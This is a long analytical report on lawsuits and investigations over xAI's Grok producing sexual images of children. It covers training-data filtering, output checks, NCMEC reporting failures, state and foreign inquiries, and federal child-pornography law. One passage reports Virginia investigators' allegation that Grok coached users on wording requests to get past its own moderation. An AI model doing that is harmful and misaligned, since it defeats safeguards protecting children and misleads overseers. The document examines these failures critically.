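Stability AI's experience suggests that filtering sexual content out of training data affects what a model generates. The company said it did this for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, partly to make the model less able to generate CSAM. Researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual and other unsafe content, Michigan Public reports. They also found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it.

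Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the March suit, says Stability AI then "rolled those guardrails right back" for profit. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong". Other changes in version 2 also annoyed users, so the filtering may not be the only reason it was unpopular. Still, a developer that removes sexual content can expect to lose some customers.

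Musk seems to have recognized the commercial value of sexual content. The March complaint cites an August 2025 post in which he defended spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes. According to the complaint, he was referring to pornography having been easier to find on VHS. If so, the post is decent evidence that xAI offered sexual content for business reasons, but it doesn't show whether Musk expected pictures of children.

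### Checking the finished picture

An output check examines a picture before the user sees it and withholds it if it breaks the rules. It can detect a young face or a naked body however the user phrased the request. Its main weakness is judging age, because software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old and a generated person has no true age.

A strict setting will block some harmless pictures. During the surge, Grok posted about 420,000 images a day on X. If a strict setting had wrongly blocked 1% of them, users would have missed about 4,200 harmless pictures a day, which is a minor inconvenience for a free feature.

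The March complaint cites a January 2026 Wired report about a researcher who reviewed 800 archived links to Grok Imagine pictures and videos. Slightly under 10% appeared to contain CSAM, some of it photorealistic. That percentage may not apply to everything Grok Imagine made, because the researcher reviewed only archived links. But if the researcher was right about even a few dozen of the links that appeared to contain CSAM, xAI's output checks on that part of the service were either missing or failed badly.

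### Limiting edits of real people

A developer can avoid having to judge a person's age by blocking sexual edits of any photograph of a real person. This would protect adults as well as children, and would have covered both Jane Doe 4 and Jane Doe 5. It would not cover pictures made from a written description alone, and the software would still have to recognise which edits are sexual.

Jane Doe 1's complaint says that while competitors added guardrails against "nudified" images, xAI "did the opposite" and built Grok's editing directly into X. xAI adopted a version of these guardrails for Grok on X in January 2026, after the surge. The Christian Post's *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged in 2025* quotes a statement in which the company says it had "implemented technological measures" and removes CSAM and non-consensual nudity.

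The measures left gaps. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, cited an April NBC News investigation that found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos despite xAI's assurances (NCOSE, 2026). We can't tell from these examples how often Grok refused such requests.

### Were xAI's rivals any better?

In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, publicly committed to child-safety principles written by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, to test whether their models could produce it, and to keep looking for abuse after release. xAI was not one of the ten. Signing is a weak guarantee, since Stability AI signed and is now xAI's co-defendant in the March suit.

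OpenAI's published safety account of GPT-4o's image tool, from March 2025, also describes separate checks on the request, uploaded pictures and the finished image. The company says it reports all the CSAM it finds to NCMEC, including uploads and requests, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

The March complaint says xAI's competitors all designed their tools without the ability to make explicit images, which is too generous to them unless "explicit" means only nudity and sexual acts. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. Reuters found in August 2025 that chatbots on Meta's platforms had made photorealistic pictures of female celebrities in lingerie, and one of a teenage actor that Meta said its tools should never have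 produced. Anthropic is also an odd company for the complaint to include, because its Claude models are known for reading pictures, not for generating photorealistic ones.

By July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused when NPR asked them to put a woman in a bikini, while the free version of xAI's Grok returned an error loading images. This was only one request, and the error could have been a deliberate block or a fault.

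Martin says police told Jane Doe 4 that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other AI models. This account is third-hand, and one offender's preference doesn't show how the models compare. The better-documented differences from other models are that xAI advertised a sexual setting for pictures and that Grok published its edits on X, where strangers could see them and copy the idea.

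### xAI's reports to NCMEC

Reporting can stop a user from making more images, though it doesn't prevent the first one. A useful report gives police the user's identity and location, along with the material.

According to Lieff Cabraser, the amended March complaint alleges that NCMEC had found by early 2026 that 90% of xAI's reports were not actionable, because xAI "declined" to include information that would let police trace offenders. The figure matches what NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley in March 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC said "more than 90%" of xAI's 2025 reports were originally unusable because they lacked user information. That is more than 120,000 of 135,000 reports.

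The plaintiffs' lawyers leave out that NCMEC then met xAI's staff at the company's headquarters in 2025, got too little from them and took the matter to X Corp., which runs the social network X. They also leave out that xAI afterward resubmitted all its past reports with fuller details.

xAI tells the story more favourably. Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote to Grassley that xAI had "promptly" arranged a meeting after NCMEC's feedback in late 2025 and had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. His letter doesn't mention that NCMEC had to go over the heads of xAI's staff. "Declined" may be too strong for what xAI did, but "promptly" is hard to square with NCMEC's account.

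Other large companies had serious reporting problems too. These are NCMEC's findings for 2025, as the committee published them:

| Company | Reports in 2025 | A main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | More than 90% originally not actionable |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | None actionable |
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking |
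| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | No location or account details for people in reported chats |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% included location information |

NCMEC did not put xAI on its 2025 list of "poor reporter" companies, whose reports lacked location information at least half the time. It probably counted the resubmitted versions. In April Grassley (2026) told Musk that NCMEC said xAI had improved but could do more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC was satisfied by August that xAI had made substantive changes, and xAI's reports now include the user's image prompt where relevant.

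In xAI's answer, Fernández wrote that every report submitted in 2026 contained the fuller information, and that xAI had also added IP addresses, which help police locate a user. Yet the February 2026 tip about Jane Doe 4 allegedly had no IP address, and xAI allegedly didn't supply one when investigators repeatedly asked. Both accounts could be true if xAI began adding IP addresses after February, since the letter doesn't give a date for the change. Whether a poor report makes a company liable to the victim is a separate legal question.

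The totals also differ. Fernández counted over 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April, but xAI's July court filing gave 73,604 for the year. The April figure may include old reports that xAI resubmitted in January, or the July figure may cover only some kinds of report.

These records could help Jane Doe 1. If someone uploaded one of her catalogued images to Grok and xAI caught it, NCMEC should have a report, possibly with the user's request attached. xAI says it keeps the underlying data for the required 12 months, so records from the January 2026 surge would start to expire in January 2027 if the lawsuit did not oblige it to keep them.

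## What have public authorities done about Grok's images of children?

Public authorities have mostly responded to Grok's images of children with investigations that are still open and lawsuits that no court has decided. No regulator or prosecutor appears to have found that xAI trained Grok on CSAM, or to have fined the company over the images. None of the official action is known to concern Jane Doe 1 in particular.

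| Authority | Action | What it amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November 2026 | Allegation |
| City of Baltimore | Lawsuit, March 2026 | Allegation |
| California attorney general | Inquiry opened 14 January 2026, cease-and-desist letter two days later | Investigation and allegation |
| 35 attorneys general | Joint letter, January 2026 | Demand without legal force |
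| Ofcom (UK) | Inquiry opened 12 January 2026 | Investigation |
| European Commission | Inquiry opened 26 January 2026 | Investigation |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Inquiry opened February 2026 | Investigation |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Existing inquiry widened January 2026 | Investigation |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal inquiry into X | Investigation |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporary bans on Grok, January 2026 | Restriction |

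The two bans are the closest thing to a penalty. Both governments acted within about two weeks of the surge, so the bans are weak evidence of anything that wasn't already public. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for matters unrelated to Grok, such as its paid check marks.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Virginia and Oregon are suing SpaceX, X, xAI (under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence) and other Musk companies. Novak Jones (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Child Sexual Abuse Images*, reports that they are the first states to sue over Grok's images and that each filed in its own state courts.

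Both suits rest on consumer-protection law. The states mainly argue that the companies told the public Grok was safe when it wasn't. On this theory, the people wronged include everyone who used X believing those assurances. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Jones says he is seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X".

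Virginia could therefore win on this argument without identifying any child or proving that any particular image was illegal. That makes its case easier than Jane Doe 1's, but a victory would confirm less of what she alleges. The two cases overlap on safeguards. Virginia has to show that they were worse than the companies said, and Jane Doe 1 alleges that they were very weak.

The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the disputed assurances include X's claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. xAI can answer that it suspended more than 52,000 accounts this year. The states will presumably reply that suspending users afterwards is different from preventing the images.

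Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. It will leave the number of violations to be proved at trial, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. Counting fifty misleading statements would give $125,000, while counting a million misled account holders would give $2.5 billion. Both states also want the companies to hand over profits from the alleged violations and stop the practices.

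### How much of the states' evidence is new

Rankin notes that Virginia's and Oregon's complaints both draw heavily on news reporting. Both also use the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates, as does Jane Doe 1's complaint, and Virginia quotes the same published instructions to Grok as the Tennessee teenagers' complaint. Because these lawsuits cite the same study, its estimates count as one piece of evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* that both states hired the firm of a former New Jersey attorney general, so they did not work independently of each other.

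Investigators in the Virginia attorney general's office found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and would advise users how to word requests to get past the moderation, according to Novak Jones. This fits Jane Doe 1's argument that Grok's filters depend too much on a user's phrasing.

This remains an allegation until Virginia presents the tests in court and xAI can question them. News reports don't include the number of attempts or whether the advice worked every time. A chatbot's explanation of its own filters can also be made up, so the advice alone would prove little. The evidence would be much stronger if the investigators followed the advice and Grok then made an image it had just refused to make. The Record reports that the states allege Grok can still produce non-consensual sexual images, but that claim is about people of any age.

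The suits also cite the Center's finding that almost 30% of the images of children in its sample were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, and that many remained available at separate web addresses after X had removed the posts. That is about 30 of the 101 images, and some of them may have been legal. The finding is relevant to the training allegation because the longer a picture stays on X, the more chances xAI has to copy it.

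Other evidence is weaker. Virginia points out that the companies promoted Grok as having a "rebellious streak", which The Record presents as a sign that executives knew it could make CSAM, but xAI was already using that phrase in 2023, when Grok only wrote text.

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says SpaceX "knowingly designed a product" without obviously necessary safeguards. Jane Doe 1's lawyers also use the word "knowingly", but to describe the training of Grok on abuse images. Proving Rayfield's claim would not prove theirs, because someone could know that a filter was missing without knowing what was in the training data.

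Stanciuc reports that the company told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action. In its statement on the day of the suit, the company blamed users who evaded its safeguards and said it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. X's safety team also posted a statement, which Novak Jones says did not directly address the lawsuits. As reported, neither statement answers the claim that Grok coached users.

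### California and the other American authorities

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) tells xAI to stop:

- creating or publishing sexually explicit material of people who had not consented, or who were minors when it was made;
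- helping anyone else to do so;
- creating or helping to distribute any image, including an AI-generated one, that shows someone who is or appears to be under 18 in real or simulated sexual conduct.

He gave xAI five days to describe what it was doing about the problem.

The announcement is inconsistent about how much Bonta's office had established. It says that the listed actions violate California law, but Bonta calls the reported material "potentially illegal", and the announcement says that xAI "appears to be" facilitating it. The most serious claim, that Grok had made photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity, is qualified by "reportedly", which suggests that his office had not verified such images.

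Bonta would have to go to court to enforce his cease-and-desist letter. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, listed the case as "under investigation" in the spring. Coverage of the Virginia and Oregon suits in November mentioned only that California had opened an inquiry, so the state had probably not announced a result by then.

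Later in January, a bipartisan group of 35 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to xAI. They asked the company to make Grok unable to produce non-consensual sexual images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their pictures. Virginia and Oregon were among the signatories, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

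When it announced the same letter, the North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that xAI's recent measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images". This acknowledgement helps xAI a little because it came from an office that was criticising the company at the time. It is consistent with what AI Forensics and the New York Times found on X, but it concerns sexualised images in general and doesn't show whether the most serious ones became rarer.

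In March the City of Baltimore (2026) became the first American public authority known to have sued xAI over the images. It accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices under the city's consumer ordinance. It wants penalties for each violation, repayment to consumers and the company's profits from the practices.

### Inquiries in Europe and Canada

Foreign regulators are mostly asking whether X managed a risk properly or whether the companies used personal data lawfully. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating whether X broke the Online Safety Act. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that X could face fines or restrictions on its service.

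The Act mainly covers how online services handle illegal content. Ofcom said in February that the law did not let it investigate illegal images people made with the standalone Grok service. Ofcom's inquiry may therefore establish a lot about pictures on X but very little about the standalone service, where outside researchers found the most explicit material. Britain's data-protection regulator opened a separate investigation of X and xAI that month.

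The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including the risk of spreading content that may amount to CSAM. If X wrote a risk assessment before the launch, it could show what the company expected and help anyone trying to prove what xAI's leaders knew, whatever the Commission decides.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the European Union because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. The commission's inquiry concerns the use of Europeans' personal data, "including children", by Grok's generative features on X, according to SpaceX's share-offering documents, quoted in *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). In Canada, the Privacy Commissioner is investigating whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information to make deepfakes.

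Paris prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation into several suspected offences, including complicity in distributing CSAM, and in April Musk ignored a summons for questioning, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Investigations in Britain, Canada, Brazil and California were also continuing at that point.

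SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries like these. A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks even if it thinks the accusations are false, so the warning is not an admission. In the same documents, SpaceX said it would defend itself "vigorously".

### Criminal cases against users

A criminal case could give better evidence of what Grok made than any of these inquiries. Police can seize a suspect's devices and get a warrant for his account records, which may include his requests, the pictures he uploaded and what Grok returned. Unlike outside researchers, they can also lawfully examine the images.

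Much less is publicly known about these cases. KQED reports that one plaintiff in the January suit over sexual deepfakes, identified in court papers as South Carolina Roe, learned on 26 February that police had arrested her father on charges related to possessing and distributing CSAM. She alleges that he used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor so that the two of them appeared to have just had sex. Nobody shared those images on X.

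If her account is right, Grok used photographs of a real child to produce something far worse than the swimwear pictures that make up part of the Center's count. But she alleges this in a civil suit, and KQED doesn't report whether the criminal charges cover those images. A court could convict a man of possessing other CSAM without considering what Grok did.

The same caution applies to the at least 244 arrests that xAI says followed its reports to NCMEC. According to *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026), xAI has also sued at least three users, while challenging Minnesota's law against "nudification" tools.

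Criminal cases can also delay civil ones. xAI has asked the judge in the January suit to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Federal law requires a pause when a civil suit over a child's injury arises from the same events as a pending prosecution in which that child is the victim. If prosecutors charged someone with using Grok to make images of Jane Doe 1, xAI might ask for a pause in her case too, although she is now an adult. The prosecution could produce the best evidence for her generation claim, but a pause could prevent her from using it for a year or more.

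Jane Doe 1's complaint says people found CSAM depicting her "on xAI" through criminal cases, among other ways. Records from even one of those cases might show who asked for an image and what input that person gave Grok.

### Has any authority checked the training data?

No authority is publicly known to have searched Grok's training data for CSAM. California's demands all concern creating and distributing images, and none of the four demands in the attorneys general's joint letter mentions training. The Virginia and Oregon suits, as reported, concern safeguards and what the companies said about them.

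Two privacy regulators have come closer to the lawsuit's claim by investigating AI training. Canada's Privacy Commissioner began investigating X's use of Canadians' personal information to train AI in February 2025, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry that April into training Grok on Europeans' public posts. Both investigations began months before the surge and concern whether the training complied with privacy law, which regulators can decide without looking for abuse images.

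Privacy regulators' findings could still matter to Jane Doe 1. Her argument that xAI trained on abuse images posted to X depends partly on whether the company copied pictures as well as text. A regulator can demand that xAI disclose whether it did, which posts it used, and when.

An earlier Irish case gives Jane Doe 1 some help. In August 2024, after the Irish regulator went to court, X agreed to suspend training Grok on European users' public posts from the previous three months. This is better evidence than terms of service under which X "may" share posts, because the dispute was over data X had already started to process. The case doesn't establish that the data included pictures, and xAI did not release its own image generator until that December.

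American prosecutors could find out more by getting a warrant for xAI's datasets and having NCMEC compare the files with its hash lists. They would first need probable cause, and a judge might not find it in an inference from terms of service.

### Could Jane Doe 1 use what the authorities find?

Jane Doe 1 can't use the states' complaints as proof, but federal evidence rules allow a civil court to consider factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. A report by the Virginia investigators on their tests of Grok might qualify, and so might a published decision by a foreign regulator. xAI could object that a foreign regulator was applying different law, but that objection matters less if she only wants to prove a fact, such as whether pictures were in a dataset.

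Jane Doe 1's lawyers could also use a guilty plea or conviction for a serious crime as evidence, but only of facts the conviction depended on. If a man pleaded guilty to producing CSAM with Grok and the charge specified Grok, his plea would help them show what the system could make. xAI could still dispute what happened, because it was not a party to his case.

If a state won at trial, Jane Doe 1 might be able to stop xAI from contesting facts decided in that case. A federal court generally gives a state judgment the effect it would have in that state's own courts. Oregon sometimes lets a person who was not in the first case rely on a finding against the same defendant, but Virginia has traditionally refused. An Oregon victory could therefore help her more than a Virginia one, even though the two states' complaints are so similar.

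A settlement is more likely than a verdict and would help her much less. Companies usually settle without admitting anything, and the evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove the disputed claim.

The information xAI gives the authorities may help Jane Doe 1 more than any result they reach. xAI's own statements, including its letter to Senator Grassley about reports to NCMEC, are usually admissible against it. Her lawyers can also ask xAI for relevant documents it has given to Virginia, Oregon or California. xAI will probably object that some are confidential, but it would have trouble arguing that documents it has already collected are too expensive to find.

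## What must Jane Doe 1 prove under federal law?

To win on her main claims, Jane Doe 1 must prove that xAI committed a federal child-pornography crime and that the crime injured her. She doesn't need a criminal conviction, and she only has to show that her account is more likely true than not. But much of her case could still fail because every crime she relies on requires xAI to have acted knowingly, and because Masha's Law may not cover pictures that Grok made of her when she was an adult.

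### Her claims

Hetzscholdt's machine-written summary lists the principal claims as Masha's Law (§ 2255), § 2252A and § 2252A(f), all in the main federal criminal code. Section 2252A makes it a crime to trade in or possess child pornography. Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, so Jane Doe 1 needs § 2255 or § 2252A(f) to sue.

Masha's Law is the more generous of the two. Under the official text, govinfo's *Title 18 § 2255*, a plaintiff has to prove that:

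- someone violated one of the listed federal laws, which include § 2252A;
- she was a victim of that violation "while a minor";
- she suffered a personal injury as a result, at whatever age.

A plaintiff who proves all this is entitled to damages, or to a fixed $150,000 if she can't prove a larger loss. Congress passed the law in 2006, not in 2018 as CyberScoop reports. The law let adults sue under an older section and raised the fixed sum from $50,000. In 2022 Congress abolished the time limit for suing.

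Section 2252A(f) is open to more people. Under govinfo's *Title 18 § 2252A*, "any person aggrieved" by the crimes in that section, whatever their age at the time, may sue, as may anyone aggrieved by violations of § 1466A, a separate law on obscene images of child sexual abuse. But the section sets no fixed sum, and the court decides what relief is appropriate.

News reports don't list which parts of § 2252A Jane Doe 1 relies on. *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), the complaint in the Tennessee teenagers' separate suit, contains three Masha's Law counts based on producing, distributing and possessing child pornography. Jane Doe 1's lawyer in the August suit, Margaret Mabie, accuses xAI of the same three things, so the August complaint probably uses the same paragraphs of § 2252A.

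| Part of § 2252A(a) | What xAI must have done knowingly | What could fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2) | Received or distributed child pornography | Downloading her images for training, or publishing Grok's images of her |
| (5)(B) | Possessed it | Keeping her images in a dataset, or keeping uploads and outputs on a server |
| (7) | Distributed an "adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor", or produced one intending to distribute it | Altering one of her photographs and posting the result |

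The teenagers' complaint has ten more counts, including defective design and negligence, for which carelessness is enough. If Jane Doe 1's complaint contains only the federal claims that Hetzscholdt lists, a jury that thought xAI had been careless but unaware would have to find for the company.

### "Sexualised" is not the legal test

Under federal law, child pornography must show "sexually explicit conduct", which means real or simulated sexual acts, sadistic or masochistic abuse, or "lascivious exhibition" of the genital or pubic area. Many of the pictures researchers counted during the January surge would not meet that definition, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear.

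Nudity alone is not enough either. Spencer Elden, who appeared naked as a baby on the cover of Nirvana's 1991 album *Nevermind*, sued the band and others under Masha's Law in 2021. Fernando Olguin, a federal judge in California, ruled against him in September 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Naked baby on Nirvana album cover wasn't child porn victim*. Olguin considered why the photographer had taken the picture and how the band had used it. He compared the picture to "a family photo of a nude child bathing", FOX LA's *Nirvana wins in court* reports.

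Judges in such cases often use the Dost factors, six questions from a 1986 California case. They include whether the picture focuses on the child's genitals, whether the pose or setting is sexual, and whether the picture is designed to arouse a viewer. Jackson Walker, the law firm that defended the album's photographer, quotes Olguin as finding that no factor apart from nudity came close.

A picture of a clothed child can qualify as a lascivious exhibition if it presents the child's body in a sexual way, because Congress declared in 1994 that nudity isn't required. A court would therefore have to look at each of the Center's images to know how many were illegal. The British finding of sexualised images of girls on the dark web doesn't by itself show that those images were illegal under US law, because British law covers "indecent" photographs of children, a wider category.

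Meeting the definition is much less of an obstacle for Jane Doe 1 than for most other people Grok allegedly depicted. Her original photographs show the abuse of a young child, and an altered version that kept the sexual content would almost certainly qualify. But she has to prove that the pictures Grok made meet the definition, because a generated picture could show her face without showing anything explicit.

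### When does an altered image count?

Federal law divides child pornography into three categories:

- **(A)** images whose makers used a real minor in sexually explicit conduct;
- **(B)** computer images "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor in such conduct;
- **(C)** images that someone "created, adapted, or modified" to make an identifiable minor appear to be engaging in it.

The old photographs belong in category A. The images she says Grok made of her fit category C best, although an edit that preserved much of the original abuse scene might also belong in category A.

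An "identifiable minor" can be an adult by the time somebody makes the picture, because the definition also covers a person "whose image as a minor was used" to make it. So a picture that Grok made in 2026 from a woman's childhood photograph can be child pornography even though she is now an adult. She must be recognisable by her face, likeness or another feature, such as a birthmark, but nobody has to prove her name.

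These words favour the claim that Grok altered a photograph. If a user uploaded a picture of her, Grok plainly used her image. If Grok drew only on its training, xAI can argue that a picture that contributed slightly to billions of parameters was not "used" in making any particular output. That argument would be weak if the output closely reproduced one of her photographs, but much stronger if it only resembled her.

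Category C includes images that someone "created", but the crime in paragraph (7) covers only an "adapted or modified depiction". xAI could argue that a picture generated from scratch is created and not adapted. If a court agreed, Jane Doe 1 would have to rely on the paragraphs about distribution and possession, which cover all three categories.

Her case is less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if she is recognisable. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely "appear" to show a minor, because it covered computer-made pictures whose production involved no child. The plaintiffs had not challenged the ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, so the Court didn't rule on it, but it noted that such pictures affect real children's interests. In 2003, Congress replaced the rejected wording with "indistinguishable"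 and barred people accused over category C images from using the defence that they used no actual minor.

xAI may still raise the First Amendment, but *Free Speech Coalition* would help it most if the pictures showed an invented child. This is one more reason that the Canadian Centre's identification matters.

### Was she a victim "while a minor"?

Any crime xAI committed against Jane Doe 1 happened when she was an adult, because NCMEC identified her in the early 2000s and xAI was founded in 2023. The Tennessee teenagers don't have this problem, because their complaint describes each of them as a minor now or "during the operative time".

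On a plain reading, xAI has the better argument. Masha's Law gives a claim to someone who "while a minor, was a victim of a violation" and was injured by it, "regardless of whether the injury occurred while such person was a minor". In the same sentence, Congress removed the age limit for the injury but kept it for the violation. On that reading, an adult can sue over something a defendant did when she was ten, including for harm that appeared when she was thirty, but not over something he did after she turned eighteen.

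The legislative history favours Jane Doe 1. Before 2006 only "any minor who is" a victim could sue, so survivors lost the right on their 18th birthday even if strangers kept trading their pictures. Senator John Kerry, who sponsored the 2006 change, said he wanted those survivors to be able to recover damages when people downloaded their images after they turned 18. If someone downloads a picture of a 30-year-old woman's childhood abuse, the crime happens when she is 30, so xAI's reading would exclude the people Kerry described. But judges today tend to give a sponsor's explanation less weight than the statute's text, and the 2006 change would still have some effect under xAI's reading.

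She could also argue that she was a victim as a child, because the man who abused her committed one of the listed crimes, and that she still suffers from that crime. But the injury must result from "such violation", which on this argument is the abuser's crime, so a court would need a further reason to make xAI pay for it.

Elden's case helps her somewhat. A judge had dismissed it as too late under the ten-year limit then in force, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose published decisions bind judges in California, revived it. Judge Ikuta (2023), in *Elden v. Nirvana L.L.C*, held that each republication of child pornography may be a new personal injury, so Elden could sue over those in the ten years before he filed. That period began in 2011, when he was about 20, so he was an adult at the time of every republication in it.

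The Ninth Circuit's decision to revive Elden's lawsuit gives some support to the view that adults can sue over material published when they were adults, but it does not settle the question. The appeal was about a deadline, and Ikuta described the republications as new injuries, which the statute already allows to occur in adulthood. Elden also accused some of the same defendants of wronging him when he was a baby, whereas xAI did nothing to Jane Doe 1 when she was a child. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nirvana Nevermind Cover Baby's Child Pornography Lawsuit Isn't Barred* points out that the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether the cover was child pornography, so the 2025 ruling against Elden did not contradict the earlier decision.

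The Canadian Centre supported Elden in that appeal through a joint brief with CHILD USA, an American child-protection think tank. xAI's lawyers might suggest that this makes the Canadian Centre a biased witness about Jane Doe 1's images. The objection would be weak, since an organisation can want survivors to win lawsuits and still identify her images correctly.

Section 2252A(f) avoids the age question because it lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and a woman whose childhood abuse someone has turned into new abuse imagery is aggrieved in any ordinary sense of the word. Having this second claim slightly weakens her argument under Masha's Law, because xAI can say that its reading would still leave adult survivors a remedy. The difference between the two claims is mostly money. If she can use only § 2252A(f), she loses the fixed $150,000 and has to prove how much harm xAI caused.

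### What did xAI have to know?

A company that hosts, copies or generates an illegal picture commits none of these crimes unless it knows both that the picture is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. The Supreme Court established this rule in a 1994 case about § 2252, and courts also apply it to § 2252A. xAI probably would not have to know who the child was.

Recklessness does not meet this standard. Gizmodo quotes Mabie as saying that xAI must face the consequences of its "reckless actions". If the evidence shows only recklessness, and not that xAI acted "knowingly", as her colleague Sarah London put it, the federal claims should fail.

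Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge if a defendant believed there was a high probability of a fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An xAI manager would meet this test if an engineer had warned him that the training data probably contained CSAM and he had refused to run a hash check because he didn't want to find any. A team that had never considered the problem would merely have been negligent.

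Much of the public evidence concerns what xAI knew in general. Tech Times UK repeats the company's figure of more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026, so xAI knew that people were bringing CSAM to its services or trying to make it there. But the figure doesn't show that anybody at xAI knew of a particular picture of Jane Doe 1, let alone before Grok delivered it.

It is hard to say whether general knowledge could be enough. A delivery company knows that some parcels contain drugs, but nobody would say it knowingly possesses the drugs in each one. Jane Doe 1 can answer that a delivery company doesn't make what it carries. If xAI knew its own system was regularly making CSAM and left it running, the next illegal image was predictable. But judges are usually reluctant to treat near-certainty that some item will be illegal as knowledge about any particular item, so she will want more specific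 evidence.

The dates of the images could make a large difference. If Musk's "literally zero" statement of 14 January was true, it helps xAI with images made before then, although other people at the company may have known more. It helps much less with later images, because the Internet Watch Foundation's finding was already public and official inquiries had begun. News reports don't give the date of any Grok image of Jane Doe 1.

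The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their work. If a moderator recognised an abuse image and left it online, a court could therefore find that xAI knew about it, even if neither Musk nor any other executive had heard of it. It is less clear whether the same is true if xAI's software matched a file to a known hash but only logged the match, and nobody read the log.

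A takedown notice would be better evidence than any of this. The complaint, as CyberScoop quotes it, alleges that "takedown request efforts" were among the ways people found CSAM depicting her. If the Canadian Centre told X that a picture at a given address was CSAM and the picture stayed up, anyone responsible for X after that would struggle to deny knowing about it. Her lawyers might still have to connect the notice to the right company, since X and xAI have been separate legal entities under common ownership.

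For the training claim, Jane Doe 1 must prove that xAI knew what was in the data. The workers' accounts in Business Insider don't show this, because they concerned new, AI-generated material. An internal report that a file's hash matched her series would be very strong evidence if xAI then decided to keep the file. If xAI ran no checks at all, she would have to argue wilful blindness.

### Is training a model "possession"?

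Federal law has no separate crime of training an AI model on CSAM. Liability depends on what a developer does in the process, such as downloading a file (receipt) and keeping it (possession). The definition of "visual depiction" includes data stored on a computer disk that can be turned into a picture, so it covers an abuse photograph in a training dataset even if no one ever opens it.

xAI could therefore be liable for knowingly keeping such a photograph in a dataset it never used. Conversely, proof that Grok had learned from the photograph would not establish liability if nobody at the company knew it was there.

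In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit refused to count abuse images that a man's web browser had saved automatically, because there was no evidence that he knew about the files or could control them. The same year, it upheld the conviction of Stuart Romm, who knew that his browser saved such images and could enlarge, copy and delete them. A developer is somewhere between the two, because it deliberately writes software to collect pictures and has full control of the results, but with billions of files it may not know that any particular one is illegal.

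If xAI has deleted the dataset, Jane Doe 1 might argue that the company still possesses her images inside Grok. The statutory phrase about data "capable of conversion into a visual image" offers some support for this argument. Like a model, a compressed photograph is a string of numbers until software decodes it, and a model that can reproduce one of her photographs nearly exactly somewhat resembles a compressed file.

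The argument becomes implausible if she extends it much further. The same parameters can produce an enormous number of pictures that nobody put into them. If the ability to produce an illegal picture made a model contraband, almost any powerful image model would qualify, including models whose developers had removed every abuse image from the training data. A sensible court would ask whether the model had memorised a particular photograph, and the company would be liable only if it knew that the model had done so.

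Copyright judges have disagreed about a similar question. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its parameters did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that the parameters of OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics the models had memorised. Neither decision binds American judges, and both interpreted copyright law's rules on copies, not the word "possesses".

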